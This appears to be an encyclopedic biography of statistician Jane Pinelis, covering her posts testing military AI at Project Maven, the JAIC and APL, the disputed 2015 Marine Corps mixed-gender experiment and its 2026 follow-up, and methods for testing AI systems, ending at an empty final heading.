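# Jane Pinelis: statistician and tester of military AI

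## Her training and posts, in order

Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis is an American statistician who tests military systems, in recent years mostly ones that use artificial intelligence (AI). She was the first director of test and evaluation on Project Maven, a team the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply AI to intelligence data. Her work there included research towards standards for testing AI, according to *Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis*, a biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. She then became the first test and evaluation chief of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), at the time the Pentagon's central AI office, and later its first chief of AI assurance. Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. The Pentagon had decades of practice at this with aircraft and missiles but little with software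 that learns from data, and these three jobs were among those it created to deal with that.

She now works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), where she also leads a Pentagon assessment of ground combat units. In July 2026, The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported that the assessment had revived an argument over a Marine Corps experiment she helped lead in 2015.

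### A statistician's training

Pinelis earned a BS in statistics, economics and mathematics, then an MA and a PhD in statistics, all at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, according to AIAA and CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. *Yevgenia Pinelis, Director of Test and Evaluation*, a profile from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, instead places her at Michigan State. This is almost certainly a mistake, and the profile is also unreliable on her JAIC dates. None of her published biographies gives the title or subject of her dissertation, or the years of her degrees.

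AIAA lists her specialties as the design and analysis of experiments, quasi-experiments and observational studies, along with causal inference and propensity score methods. All of these deal with the difficulty of telling what caused a result from what merely came with it. In a randomised experiment, the analyst assigns people to groups by lot, so the groups differ, on average, only in the treatment. In a quasi-experiment or an observational study, somebody else formed the groups, or they formed on their own, so they may have differed from the start.

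One way to correct for that is to use a propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics ends up in the treated group. It is written e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x), where T = 1 means the person was treated and X is the set of measured characteristics, such as age, fitness or experience. The analyst estimates the score for everyone and then compares treated and untreated people whose scores are close. This balances the characteristics in X but doesn't correct for unmeasured ones. Software tests can have the same problem. If the best units get a new AI tool first, their good results afterwards are weak evidence that the tool works.

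### CNA and the Marine Corps

Her career in defence began at CNA, the non-profit research organisation in Virginia that runs the Center for Naval Analyses for the Navy and Marine Corps. The starting date is not public. According to AIAA's biography from 2022, when she was the JAIC's assurance chief, she had more than ten years' experience in defence and national security, so she probably started in 2012 or before. The biography also lists analyses of wargaming, precision medicine, the mental health of service members, nuclear non-proliferation and military recruiting, but doesn't name the employer for any of them.

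Her next post was at the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity, which tests equipment before Marines depend on it. There she led the design and analysis of the 2015 experiment comparing all-male with mixed-gender units, and she later co-wrote a book about it, *The Experiment of a Lifetime*. It is less clear whether the Marine Corps ever employed her. AIAA and CSIS both call the post an "assignment", and *Yevgeniya Pinelis*, an entry in the online business directory The Org, lists CNA among her employers but not the Marine Corps. That would fit if CNA had lent her out. But *Jane Pinelis Promoted to JAIC Chief of AI Assurance* (Edwards, 2024) counts the Marine Corps as a separate stop in her career.

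### The Institute for Defense Analyses

Pinelis then went to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), where she was test science lead. *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) describes IDA as a non-profit corporation that operates three federally funded research centres and answers security and science policy questions for the government. Her team supported the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official whose office Congress created in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge the services' tests. For autonomous systems, the director approves test plans as adequate, including on safety, or rejects them, and monitors the tests, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2016).

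The team's job was to bring statistical design into this work. A training course in the Test Science Research Document Library, a collection of IDA's research, breaks the method into steps: choosing what to measure, identifying the factors that could change it, and working out how much data the test needs. The last step can reduce the number of test runs. Suppose a radar's detection range might depend on ten factors with two settings each, such as day or night and calm or rough sea. Trying every combination once takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, more than most test budgets allow. With 32 runs in a balanced pattern, an analyst can still estimate the separate effect of each factor but cannot tell some of their combined effects apart.

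### Developmental and operational testing

Her later posts span two kinds of testing that the Pentagon keeps separate. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, and checks whether the system or its parts meet their requirements. Operational testing comes later, and checks whether a realistic version of the system helps its real users do the mission in realistic conditions. In *Institutionalizing a Culture of Statistical Thinking in DoD Testing*, Warner (2017) places both after the contractor's own tests, with developmental testing first, and lists four elements of operational testing: an operational environment, representative users, realistic threats and the conduct of missions. Warner was then science adviser in the office that Pinelis's team served.

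An operational test evaluates a system's effectiveness and suitability. Suitability is the degree to which troops can satisfactorily use the system in the field, and a system can pass every developmental test and still be unsuitable. The NDIA slides list many considerations for suitability, including reliability, safety, maintenance, training, documentation and the number of people needed to run the system.

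A developmental test of a model that finds vehicles in drone video would run it on footage that people have already labelled, count the missed vehicles and false alarms, and compare both figures with the requirement. An operational test would give the model to analysts on a realistic shift and measure whether they found more of what mattered, or found it sooner, than analysts without it. The model might score well on the first test and still give analysts more alerts than they can handle on the second. In a 2023 briefing in the Test Science Research Document Library, Vickers and colleagues argue that testers of AI often stop too early, stressing the accuracy of the algorithm over the performance of the whole system. But they also warn that traditional operational methods can miss new sources of risk in AI, so moving the effort to the later test is not enough.

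Pinelis came to AI from operational testing. She contributed to *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019), which outlined a framework for testing systems that make some decisions for themselves. The paper presented its suggestions as provisional and described developing trust in such a system's decisions, across every situation it might meet, as a fundamental challenge. The ten factors in the radar example are known in advance, but nobody can write an equivalent list for a machine that has to act in places its designers did not foresee, which makes that trust hard to develop.

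### Project Maven and a disputed date

At Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, Pinelis directed developmental testing of the AI models and oversaw their operational testing. Some biographies list this as a Pentagon post and others as a job at APL, a research centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins University that works mainly for the US government. Both are right. Potomac Officers Club describes her as APL's director of algorithmic warfare test and evaluation and its on-site representative to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, whose office ran Maven.

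Her start date at APL is harder to settle. She joined the JAIC in January 2020, and Edwards says she spent nearly four years at APL before that. She would then have arrived in early 2016, before Project Maven existed. But *DATAWorks 2018 Focuses on Rigorous Statistical Approaches* (Wojton, Pinelis and Freeman, 2018), IDA's July 2018 summary of a workshop on statistics in defence and aerospace testing, gives an IDA email address for Pinelis in its byline. If the address was current, she moved to APL in the second half of 2018 or in 2019, her first stint there lasted a year and a half at most, and Maven was more than a year old when she arrived as its first test director. IDA also published the 2019 briefing on autonomy, but it could have done so after she left, so the briefing doesn't help much with the date.

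Edwards may have arrived at four years by counting all the time since Pinelis joined APL, including her years at JAIC, though no source confirms this. The notice is dated June 2024, but it seems to have been written in early 2022, because it reports her promotion early that year as news and advertises a conference in February 2022. She joined APL in mid-2018, a little under four years earlier.

### The JAIC, and two jobs at once

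The Pentagon created the JAIC in 2018 to speed the use of AI across the armed services. Both Edwards and DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'* date Pinelis's arrival to January 2020. A Potomac Officers Club profile credits her with helping to oversee the office's establishment in 2018, but she was apparently still at IDA that July and had not yet taken the Maven post. The profile most likely confuses the founding of the office with the later creation of her job there.

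She announced in December 2021 that she was leaving the test and evaluation post. In January 2022 the JAIC made her its first chief of AI assurance, a new position that oversaw both test and evaluation and Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for putting its ethical principles for AI into practice. The appointment was part-time, and DefenseScoop reported that she divided her week between the JAIC and APL, where she was chief AI engineer. Her return to APL therefore overlapped with her government service, though a quick reading of her biographies would suggest it came afterwards.

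She began the new job part-time, reporting directly to the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen. She was to supervise a head of test and evaluation and a head of Responsible AI, but the JAIC had not yet filled either position at the time of the announcement. Its previous Responsible AI chief, Alka Patel, had left in October 2021, and the policy lead, Sunmin Kim, had been filling in.

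Later in 2022 the Pentagon absorbed the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which brought its data and AI work together. CSIS names Pinelis as the first chief of AI assurance at both offices, so she kept the role through the merger. The date she left it is not public, but *Jane Pinelis*, a French-language biography posted in December 2024 by the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence think tank, already puts the CDAO in her past. The biography follows the CSIS text almost word for word, and both place the assurance post "prior to" her current role at APL. Unless she left APL and later returned, that wording leaves out the overlap between the two jobs.

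The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense until 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared the move would bury the Pentagon's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy chief, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office act faster. Others besides Pinelis have led the office's assurance work. According to *David Jin*, an official CDAO biography, Jin ran a division for AI assessment and assurance before he led the rollout of GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service.

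### At APL today

Her best-documented title is chief AI engineer of APL's Applied Information Sciences Branch. CSIS says she leads scientists and analysts who develop AI, integrate it into other systems and assure it. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Artificial Intelligence*, the laboratory's AI work ranges from national security to health care and planetary defence, and includes looking for weaknesses in the technology.

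The evidence for a second title, chief scientist for special operations, is weaker. The War Horse found it on her LinkedIn profile, and The Org heads its entry with it, but The Org may have copied LinkedIn, which would make Pinelis the only source. Neither page makes clear whether the position is at APL or with a military organisation, or when it began. The 2024 biography does not include it, which suggests a recent appointment. The Org also lists an adjunct post at Johns Hopkins's Whiting School of Engineering.

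The assessment of ground combat units came to APL in April 2026. Gellman and Wolfe (2026) reported in October, in *DOD taps Johns Hopkins APL to study women in combat roles*, that the Pentagon had first given it to IDA, her former employer, and that the transfer concerned advocates for women in the military.

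## Field experiments on mixed-gender combat units

The 2015 Marine Corps experiment grew out of a Pentagon policy change in January 2013, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta lifted the rule that kept women out of ground combat units. He told the services to plan for opening those units from January 2016 and to request an exception for any jobs they wanted to keep closed. The Marine Corps ran several research projects to help its commandant decide which exceptions, if any, to request, and Marine Corps Combat Development Command's *Analysis of the Integration of Female Marines into Ground Combat Arms* (2015) brought them together. Pinelis led the design and analysis of the most direct of these, an experiment that tested whether combat units perform differently when some of their members are women.

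### Volunteers, groups and tasks

The Corps formed a unit of about 600 Marines for the experiment, though not all of them were test subjects. It planned for 330 volunteers, 253 men and 77 women. The number peaked at 382 and had fallen to 285 when the unit moved to Twentynine Palms in California for live testing. The Washington Times (2015) reported about 400 volunteers, including about 100 women. Losing a quarter of the volunteers could have affected the results, because Marines who leave a demanding programme are unlikely to be a random sample of those who started it.

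The testers compared all-male control groups with low-density mixed groups, which had fewer women, and high-density mixed groups, which had more. Marines in the various combat specialties performed 134 tasks in total, including marching seven kilometres under load, getting over an eight-foot wall, evacuating a casualty, loading artillery shells onto a truck and hitting targets with various weapons. The testers mostly scored the squad, team or crew rather than each Marine.

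The experiment was only partly randomised. A tester can decide which squad a woman joins but cannot assign anyone's sex, and the men and women who volunteered also differed in other ways. Much of the later criticism concerns those differences.

Pinelis was one of many people involved. The Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity, where she worked, designed the tests and analysed the data with statistical help from CNA, and George Mason University reviewed the design and analysis. A different office, with Laura Chewning as study lead, produced the August 2015 document that combined the experiment with the other research, so the document's broader judgements about risk and cost are not necessarily Pinelis's.

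### The results, and where the 69% comes from

Of the 134 tasks, 93 showed a statistically significant difference between the all-male group and at least one mixed group. The analysis also counted differences of 30% or more, the effect size the designers had planned the experiment to detect.

| Size of difference | All-male group better | A mixed group better | No such difference |
|---|---|---|---|
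| Any significant difference | 88 tasks (66%) | 5 tasks (4%) | 41 tasks (31%) |
| Significant and 30% or more | 28 tasks (21%) | 2 tasks (1%) | 104 tasks (78%) |

According to the public summary, as The Washington Times quoted it, all-male units "demonstrated higher performance levels on 69 percent of tasks evaluated". The correct figure is 66%, or 88 of 134 tasks. The 69% figure comes from counting all 93 tasks with a significant difference, including five on which a mixed group did better.

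Marine Corps Times' *Mixed gender teams come up short in Marines infantry experiment* (2015) repeated the 69% figure and reported that mixed teams did better on two tasks. Exactly two of the differences in favour of mixed teams were 30% or more, so the published findings seem to have counted every significant difference in favour of all-male teams but only the large ones in favour of mixed teams. The correction is small and doesn't change the direction of the result. But people remember the 69% figure, and The War Horse was still using it in 2026.

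Chance cannot explain the overall pattern. If there were no real differences, a conventional 5% threshold would produce about seven false positives in 134 comparisons, or up to about 13 if every task had two mixed groups to compare. These would split roughly evenly between all-male and mixed groups, but the actual differences favoured all-male groups 88 to 5. Chance could account for some of the five that favoured mixed groups, but probably not the two largest. Both were for accuracy with the .50-calibre machine gun, where mixed teams scored 36% higher among trained infantry and 59% higher among Marines without infantry training.

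With other weapons, the all-male groups shot better. Their probability of a hit was 0.43 with the M4 rifle, against 0.35 for mixed groups, and 0.27 with the M203 grenade launcher, against 0.15. To estimate how such gaps might affect a fight, analysts simulated 200,000 engagements between mixed rifle squads, whose accuracy was 10.4% lower on average, and an enemy as good as the all-male squads. The mixed squads won 6.2% fewer engagements. The simulation is useful for relating accuracy to combat results, but it covers only shooting and leaves out most of what happens in a battle.

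The largest gaps were in the most physical tasks, such as evacuating casualties and marching under load, and most were in the infantry. Marine Corps Combat Development Command had very little data to isolate effects in artillery, tanks and other non-infantry specialties, and it judged the risks there much lower.

### The criticisms and the replies

Ellen Haring, a retired Army colonel, told NPR in 2015 that the experiment was "a flawed design from the get-go", according to The War Horse. The most damaging objection is that many of the men came from combat units, while the women came straight from infantry school or from non-combat jobs, as Marine Corps Times reported at the time. The War Horse also reported that the women's infantry course lasted nine weeks and that the women had to meet only the minimum male fitness score to take part. Differences in performance between all-male and mixed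 squads could therefore partly reflect differences in experience.

The Center for Military Readiness, a campaign group critical of integration, has replied by quoting a Marine Corps memo that rated the female volunteers above average among women of their ranks and the male volunteers as average. This doesn't answer the objection, since a Marine can be well above average and still be new to the infantry. The group also quotes the memo's finding that mixed units did worse on time to complete tasks, movement under load and effects on targets, and that the shortfalls grew where there were more women. Statisticians usually treat an effect that grows with its suspected cause as evidence that the cause is real. But squads with more women also had more beginners, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

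One platoon consisted of men and women with no formal infantry training, which removed most of the difference in experience. If experience explained the results, the gaps should have shrunk in that platoon. But in the analysis, most of the differences of 30% or more were in the trained infantry and this untrained platoon, again usually in favour of the all-male teams. Inexperience probably exaggerated some gaps, especially in shooting, but it is unlikely to have produced them all.

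Critics also object that the experiment compared averages instead of testing whether each woman could meet the standard for the job. Colonel Anne Weinberg, deputy director of the Marine Corps office in charge of integration research, defended the choice in 2015. "We all fight as units," she said, and the Corps wanted to know what each person contributed to the unit. Both questions are reasonable, but they need separate answers. Mixed squads can be slower on average even if some of the women in them outperform many men, and a policy of admitting anyone who meets a standard depends on individual performance. By the Corps's own analysis, its performance standards at the time were not fully adequate.

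Scoring whole teams can also hide differences between their members. When mixed mortar squads evacuated a casualty, their times did not differ significantly from those of all-male squads, but in 16 of 18 trials a man carried the casualty alone. Men in rifle squads often helped women get their packs over the wall. An analyst could treat this as a weakness that the test concealed or as ordinary teamwork, and the times alone are not enough to choose between these interpretations.

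A further complaint is that the public summary left out findings favourable to mixed units, which The War Horse lists as better problem-solving, higher morale and fewer disciplinary issues. The internal analysis did contain favourable findings, but their quality varies:

- On problem-solving, Michigan State University ran a separate test of small teams. Those with one woman did as well as all-male teams or better on the mentally harder problems. The Marines were rested, so the test could not show what happens to exhausted ones.
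- On discipline, the analysis compared infantry battalions with aviation and logistics units, which include women but also differ from the infantry in many other ways.
- On morale, the task force's Marines rated their unit higher than Marines in another mixed unit rated theirs, which is not a comparison with all-male units. In surveys by CNA, support for women in combat roles fell among both male and female volunteers during the experiment, and by the end 61% of the men were opposed.

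Critics have a fair point about the summary, which gave readers a narrower picture than the Corps had. But most of the omitted evidence came from outside the 134 tasks and was weaker.

In data from the University of Pittsburgh, 34 of 84 women (40%) suffered a musculoskeletal injury, compared with 41 of 218 men (19%). Yet women were available for 96.8% of the testing time and men for 98.4%, because most injuries kept no one out for long. The Pittsburgh researchers thought prevention programmes could eliminate most of the women's injuries that led to lost training time. Of the 21 preventable ones they counted, 16 happened on marches with heavy packs.

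The War Horse reported that, according to Marine Corps briefing materials, better fitness screening would have eliminated the higher injury rate. The August analysis, however, concluded that most such measures would probably lessen the problems without eliminating them. It found that screening reduced injuries at combat training schools and could raise women's graduation rate at the infantry school from 35% to about 64%, but would drastically cut the number of eligible women.

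### Pinelis's account and the 2015 decision

Pinelis, co-author of *The Experiment of a Lifetime*, defended the work in a 2022 Forbes interview quoted by The War Horse. "This was a very politically unpopular conclusion," she said, and "There's no room for compromise when it comes to scientific rigor." Her remarks defend the integrity of the analysis. The objections about who volunteered and what the testers chose to measure are a separate matter, because a sample can limit what the data show even when the analysis is honest.

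The Marine Corps used the research to ask for nearly 50,000 positions to stay closed to women. No other service asked for exceptions. In December 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened every job to anyone who could meet its standards, according to *DOD FOIA Request* (2026), a records request by the American Civil Liberties Union and two women's organisations. Carter had 41 studies to draw on, and he didn't have to reject the experiment's data to reach his decision. In its integration plan, the Department of Defense accepted that women in the Army and Marine Corps studies had suffered more injuries, and required the services to address this as they opened the jobs. The analysis had made no recommendation on whether to open them, on the grounds that senior leaders had to decide how much risk to accept.

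### The 2026 assessment

Ten years later, on December 18, 2025, Anthony Tata, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of personnel, ordered a six-month review by IDA of how effective ground combat units had been since the change. Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report, described a seven-page memo with requests to the Army and Marine Corps for data on readiness, training, performance, casualties and command climate, and for unpublished internal studies of women in combat.

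In April 2026 the Pentagon moved the work to APL, gave it 12 months and named it the Performance, Readiness, and Integrated Mission Effectiveness Assessment. An official told Military Times that the department had recognised a need for field tests "based on established tasks, conditions, and standards", and that APL could run these tests and examine existing data. The assessment's stated aim is to find the "dominant drivers" of differences in combat performance between units. The War Horse identified Pinelis as its lead researcher.

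In theory, this design could avoid some of the weaknesses of the 2015 experiment. Women now in combat units have passed the same occupational standards as the men and may have years of experience, so the testers do not need to compare veterans with recent trainees. Testing against established standards could also answer the complaint about averages, if the standards reflect the job and stay fixed during the study. Those conditions may not hold, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants every combat job to use the "highest male standard", and the choice of standard will largely determine who passes.

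The existing data will be harder to interpret. Nobody assigned women to units at random over the past decade, so units with more women may differ in their commanders, missions or equipment. Michael McGurk, a former Army research director, asked The War Horse how a study would show that women caused a difference, rather than the leadership of the company commander or the sergeant. Propensity scores would not remove that doubt, because the quality of a sergeant's leadership is hard to record.

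Ranking "drivers" by how much of the variation between units they explain can mislead, because that amount depends on how much each factor varies as well as on its effect. Suppose each extra percentage point of women changed a unit's score by 0.5 points, the share of women had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across units, and scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The share of women would then explain (0.5 × 3)² ÷ 10² = 2.25% of the variance and would look unimportant, even though the assumed effect per person was substantial. Readers therefore need the estimated effect and its uncertainty as well as a ranking of drivers.

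### The dispute over independence

Critics doubt that the Pentagon is open to whatever the study finds. Before taking office, Hegseth said on a podcast that women should not serve in combat roles, and his 2024 book drew heavily on the 2015 experiment to argue the same. He softened this position at his confirmation hearing, telling senators that women deserved the chance to serve in any role they qualified for. Sue Fulton, who runs the Women in the Service Coalition, an advocacy group, told The War Horse she fears that the study will be "a pretext to remove women from combat arms".

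The transfer added to the suspicion. Laura Junor Pulzone, a former senior Pentagon official for personnel and readiness, said that "shopping around for researchers is not a good look". The War Horse also found that none of the 39 areas of expertise on APL's website concerned personnel, readiness or ground combat. Pinelis herself, however, has directly relevant experience, having designed a large field experiment on the same question. That experience also makes the Pentagon's explanation plausible, though the official did not say why IDA could not have added field tests, perhaps with a partner.

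Her experience also worries the critics, because she would be returning to a question on which she has already published a contested answer. In its request, the ACLU calls the earlier study "widely-discredited", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The critics have shown limits in its sample and in how the Corps presented it, but they have not shown that the measured differences were false. They have also produced no evidence that Pinelis has prejudged the new study. Neither she nor APL responded to The War Horse. The Pentagon told Military Times that it routinely reviews major policy changes, and cited its 2021 review of the repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell". Military Times observed that earlier reviews of this kind had not carried the possibility of reversing the policy.

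Publishing the study's design would do more to settle the argument than further statements about motive. On August 17, 2026, the Women in the Service Coalition asked for records of the study's scope, methods and intended use. A week later, the Pentagon refused to speed up the request, and the coalition sued the next day, according to its *FOIA Request Press Release*. The ACLU and its partners filed a broader request on August 19. They want to know how the researchers will choose participants, whether the men and women will be comparable in training, experience and past performance, how the scoring will work, and what IDA had found before the transfer. The 2015 experiment drew the most criticism on these points, and a test plan written before the field trials should cover nearly all of them.

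In October, *Groups seek clarity on motive behind Pentagon's study of women in combat* (Terrill, 2026) reported on a lawsuit over records of the study's scope, purpose, methods and expected use. No findings from the assessment are public, and APL's 12-month period for the work ends around April 2027. When a senator asked Hegseth whether he would release the results, he said the study would apply "real science" to the question but did not commit to publishing them.

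## Testing AI models and systems at Project Maven and the JAIC

Pinelis had tested Marines before she joined Project Maven. There she directed developmental testing of models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and language processing, according to AIAA. Most of the results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the models were when analysts began using them.

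These models need different measures. Counting misses and false alarms works for a vehicle detector, but a sentence has many good translations, so testing a translation model usually requires human judges or comparison with several reference texts. In facial recognition, the number of false matches depends heavily on how many photographs are searched. A system that wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 would return about ten wrong people in a search of 100,000 photographs.

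One public tool, VORTEX, may date from this work. Elliott (2022), then the CDAO's test chief, described it in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* as APL software that runs models on streaming video and analyses their output. He said it had supported tests on several Pentagon video programmes. He did not name Maven, but it was plausibly one of them, because it began with drone video and Pinelis worked there for APL.

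The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the project, is now much larger than anything she tested. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that it had more than 50,000 users. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the platform during Operation Epic Fury. Her results from Maven would be poor evidence about the current platform, even if the Pentagon published them.

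### What makes AI harder to test

Pinelis took questions at a Pentagon press briefing on September 10, 2020, according to a photo caption in *DoD Joint Artificial Intelligence Center press briefing* (Lynchard, 2021). The Department of Defense's report of the briefing, *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020), quotes only Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director. He said the office wanted confidence that its systems would work and would follow ethical and policy guidelines.

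The fullest account is an October 2021 presentation, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*. In it, Pinelis (2021) argued that AI's tasks are changeable and poorly constrained, that success is hard to define and measure, and that failures are catastrophic. Testers can try only a fraction of the conditions a system will face, and she called generalising from those results "difficult to impossible". Elliott reused the slide ten months later but shortened the phrase to "difficult".

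Test results are harder to generalise for image-recognition models than for older equipment such as radar. A radar's detection rate usually falls smoothly with distance, so an engineer who has tested it at 20 and 40 kilometres can estimate its performance at 30. Images don't vary along such a simple scale, and a model might find a truck on sand and on asphalt but miss the same truck on gravel because of an unfamiliar shadow.

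People are another source of uncertainty. On a panel described in CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, Pinelis said designers often automate tools to help humans but must also consider "how the humans might behave".

In August 2020, Pinelis also said that testers should not take so long that a system became irrelevant to the people waiting for it, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC TE&A Chief Says GSA CoE Helping With Repeatable Testing Tech* (2020). Her team worked alongside the developers and repeated its tests "until the product is good enough". That catches faults while they are still easy to fix. But if developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its score on the same data, the score rises partly because they have fitted the model to the test.

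### From the algorithm to the user

By the JAIC's own account, its testers ran algorithm, system and operational tests on every AI product (JAIC, 2020). Its products at the time included one that predicted engine failures for Special Operations Command and another that helped fire officials in California, so a single test plan would not have suited them all. Pinelis said testers could tailor the process, scaling each step to the mission.

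Testers first run the algorithm test on held-out data, which the model's developers did not use for training. A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so only unfamiliar examples show whether it has learned anything more general.

Next, testers put the model into the larger system and look for faults that the first test could not reveal. Pinelis listed five things to check:

- functionality, or whether the system does the work its designers intended
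- reliability, the probability that it performs correctly for a given length of time
- interoperability, or whether it can exchange information with other manufacturers' systems
- compatibility with other applications in the same environment
- security, including its weaknesses under attack

A vehicle detector could pass the algorithm test and fail here because it sends coordinates in a format the map software cannot read.

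Operational tests then have the system's intended users try it. Pinelis wanted smaller, more frequent trials before the main one, an approach she called "tactical testing". Each would stress one part of the mission, and together they would cover a range of environments and threats. She also divided the decisions a system might make into perceptual ones (what is this?), procedural ones (how should I do this?) and executive ones, which set goals. A tester can check a perceptual answer against a photograph but may need experienced commanders to judge a choice of goal.

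Her framework for users covered their steps from observing a situation to deciding and acting. It listed problems that an accuracy score leaves out, including complacency, excessive workload, too much or too little trust, and difficulty taking back control. Because testers cannot try everything, she wanted failures to be "graceful". A detector that marks a blurred image as uncertain and passes it to an analyst fails more gracefully than one that reports an empty road with high confidence.

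This is a sensible sequence, but the public material describes the method much better than its use. It does not include results for any one JAIC product across all three kinds of test.

### The test harness

The JAIC's testing tools included a test harness, software that runs a model on test data and calculates its accuracy and other measures. The office first used one for its Joint Logistics project. The harness ran on the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for developing AI. JAIC staff used the harness to evaluate vendors' models on representative data and recommend which to field.

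Without a harness, each vendor might report results on its own data, with its own definition of a correct answer, so a model that scored 92% could be worse than one that scored 85%. Running both models on the same examples removes that problem, and the tester can repeat the comparison with little extra work when a vendor submits an update.

The JAIC planned to extend the harness to other projects and eventually to testers across the Pentagon. By August 2022 the CDAO had several such tools, including Themis, which MORSE Corp built to test models that find objects in video or divide images into regions. Elliott described its standard "black box" formats, which let testers run different vendors' models without examining how each one works inside. Two years later the Pentagon's operational test office sponsored further work by Freeman, Adams and colleagues at Virginia Tech, described in *Development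 of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024).

A harness makes a comparison consistent, but a person still has to choose the data. If the footage chosen as representative comes mostly from clear afternoons, the harness will mainly measure performance in those conditions.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a tester runs a vehicle detector on footage containing 150 vehicles, 100 filmed by day and 50 by night. The contract requires the detector to find at least 70% of vehicles. The intervals show the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with each result.

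| Footage | Vehicles found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| Night | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Pooled | 120 of 150 | 80% | 73% to 86% |

The detector passes comfortably on the pooled figures, with the whole interval above the required 70%, but it probably fails at night. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of footage. A unit that saw 80% of its vehicles at night would expect to find (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 60%) = 66% of them, which is below the requirement.

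The tester should next look at the 20 vehicles the detector missed at night. If most were small or partly hidden, darkness may not be the main cause of the misses. The tester should also count false alarms, because a detector can find every vehicle by marking every object as a vehicle.

More night data would help, since the interval still just includes 70%. Narrowing it to about five points either side of 60% would take roughly 370 vehicles, which should come from many separate flights. Vehicles in the same video share weather, camera and road, so each adds less information than an independent example would. If the original 50 came from five videos of ten vehicles each, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same video, they would carry about as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 18 independent vehicles. The night interval would then run from about 38% to 79%, and the tester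 could say much less about whether the detector meets the requirement.

If the weakness is real, the developers can retrain the model on night footage, and the tester then needs fresh footage to check it. The unit could instead use the detector only by day, or run a tactical test at night to see whether analysts notice the vehicles the detector misses.

### Hiring outside testers

Few Pentagon offices had people who could test AI, and hiring a company meant arranging a contract first. In February 2021, Pinelis said that funding and a contract vehicle connected companies that had useful technology with the troops who needed it, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Without that connection, a project could end in the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and a system in service.

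The JAIC responded with a blanket purchase agreement. The government settles general terms with a group of vendors once, and individual offices order from them without starting a new procurement each time. Pinelis listed services covering all three levels of testing, as well as data preparation, human factors, adversarial attacks and emergent behaviour. The agreement is open to every US government agency, according to Tradewind's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*.

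On February 9, 2021, Pinelis said the JAIC planned to award agreements for AI evaluation support that month (Edwards, 2021). But the office did not request proposals until February 11. It expected to award 15 to 25 agreements with a total potential value of $249.5 million and a five-year ordering period (Edwards, 2021). In early 2022, 79 vendors received awards, 44 of them small businesses.

The $249 million was the most that could be spent under the whole arrangement, not the amount spent. The figure is easy to misread because GovConWire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022) presented the full sum as one company's award, and Leishman's *LMI to Support Defense AI Development Under $249M Test & Evaluation BPA* (2022) gave the same figure for a consultancy. The JAIC's official notice limits each agreement to $15 million. If all 79 vendors reached that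 limit, they would receive $1.185 billion, so the government plainly did not expect them all to reach it.

There is little public evidence of how much anyone bought. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073 Blanket Purchase Agreement*, a database entry for Scale AI's agreement, shows 0% of the $249 million ceiling used. Rounding could hide orders of up to about $1.2 million, and the entry does not cover sales by the other 78 vendors. It also shows that the government extended the ordering period by a year, to January 27, 2027, so officials apparently still wanted the option to buy. The agreement removed an obstacle to hiring testers, but it is unclear whether it led to much more testing.

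### How independent were the tests?

The CDAO, which took over the agreement from the JAIC, advertises "vetted vendors to perform independent T&E services". But Pinelis's team tested the JAIC's products from inside the groups that built them. Her testers reported to an organisation that wanted those products to succeed, and they shared its deadlines.

This arrangement is reasonable for developmental testing, because developers need to hear about faults early and from people who understand the system. The case for an outside evaluator, such as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is stronger when someone must decide whether to field the product.

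Two things reduced the JAIC's conflict of interest. In the logistics project it was comparing vendors' models, so it had less reason to favour any one of them, though it still had a reason to want one to pass. And by February 2021, Nextgov reported, the office had shifted from building products to helping the rest of the Pentagon adopt AI. No public evidence shows that Pinelis's team passed a weak product, but so few results were published that outsiders can check little of its work.

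Using an outside tester does not guarantee independence, because the office that chooses and pays the tester may also decide what it measures and who sees the report. Some vendors also have interests of their own. Scale AI, for example, sells AI technology to the government and holds one of the testing agreements, so it would need to stay away from tests of its own products and its competitors'. Testing would be more independent if someone other than the product's manager approved the test plan and received the results directly.

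### From single models to AI agents

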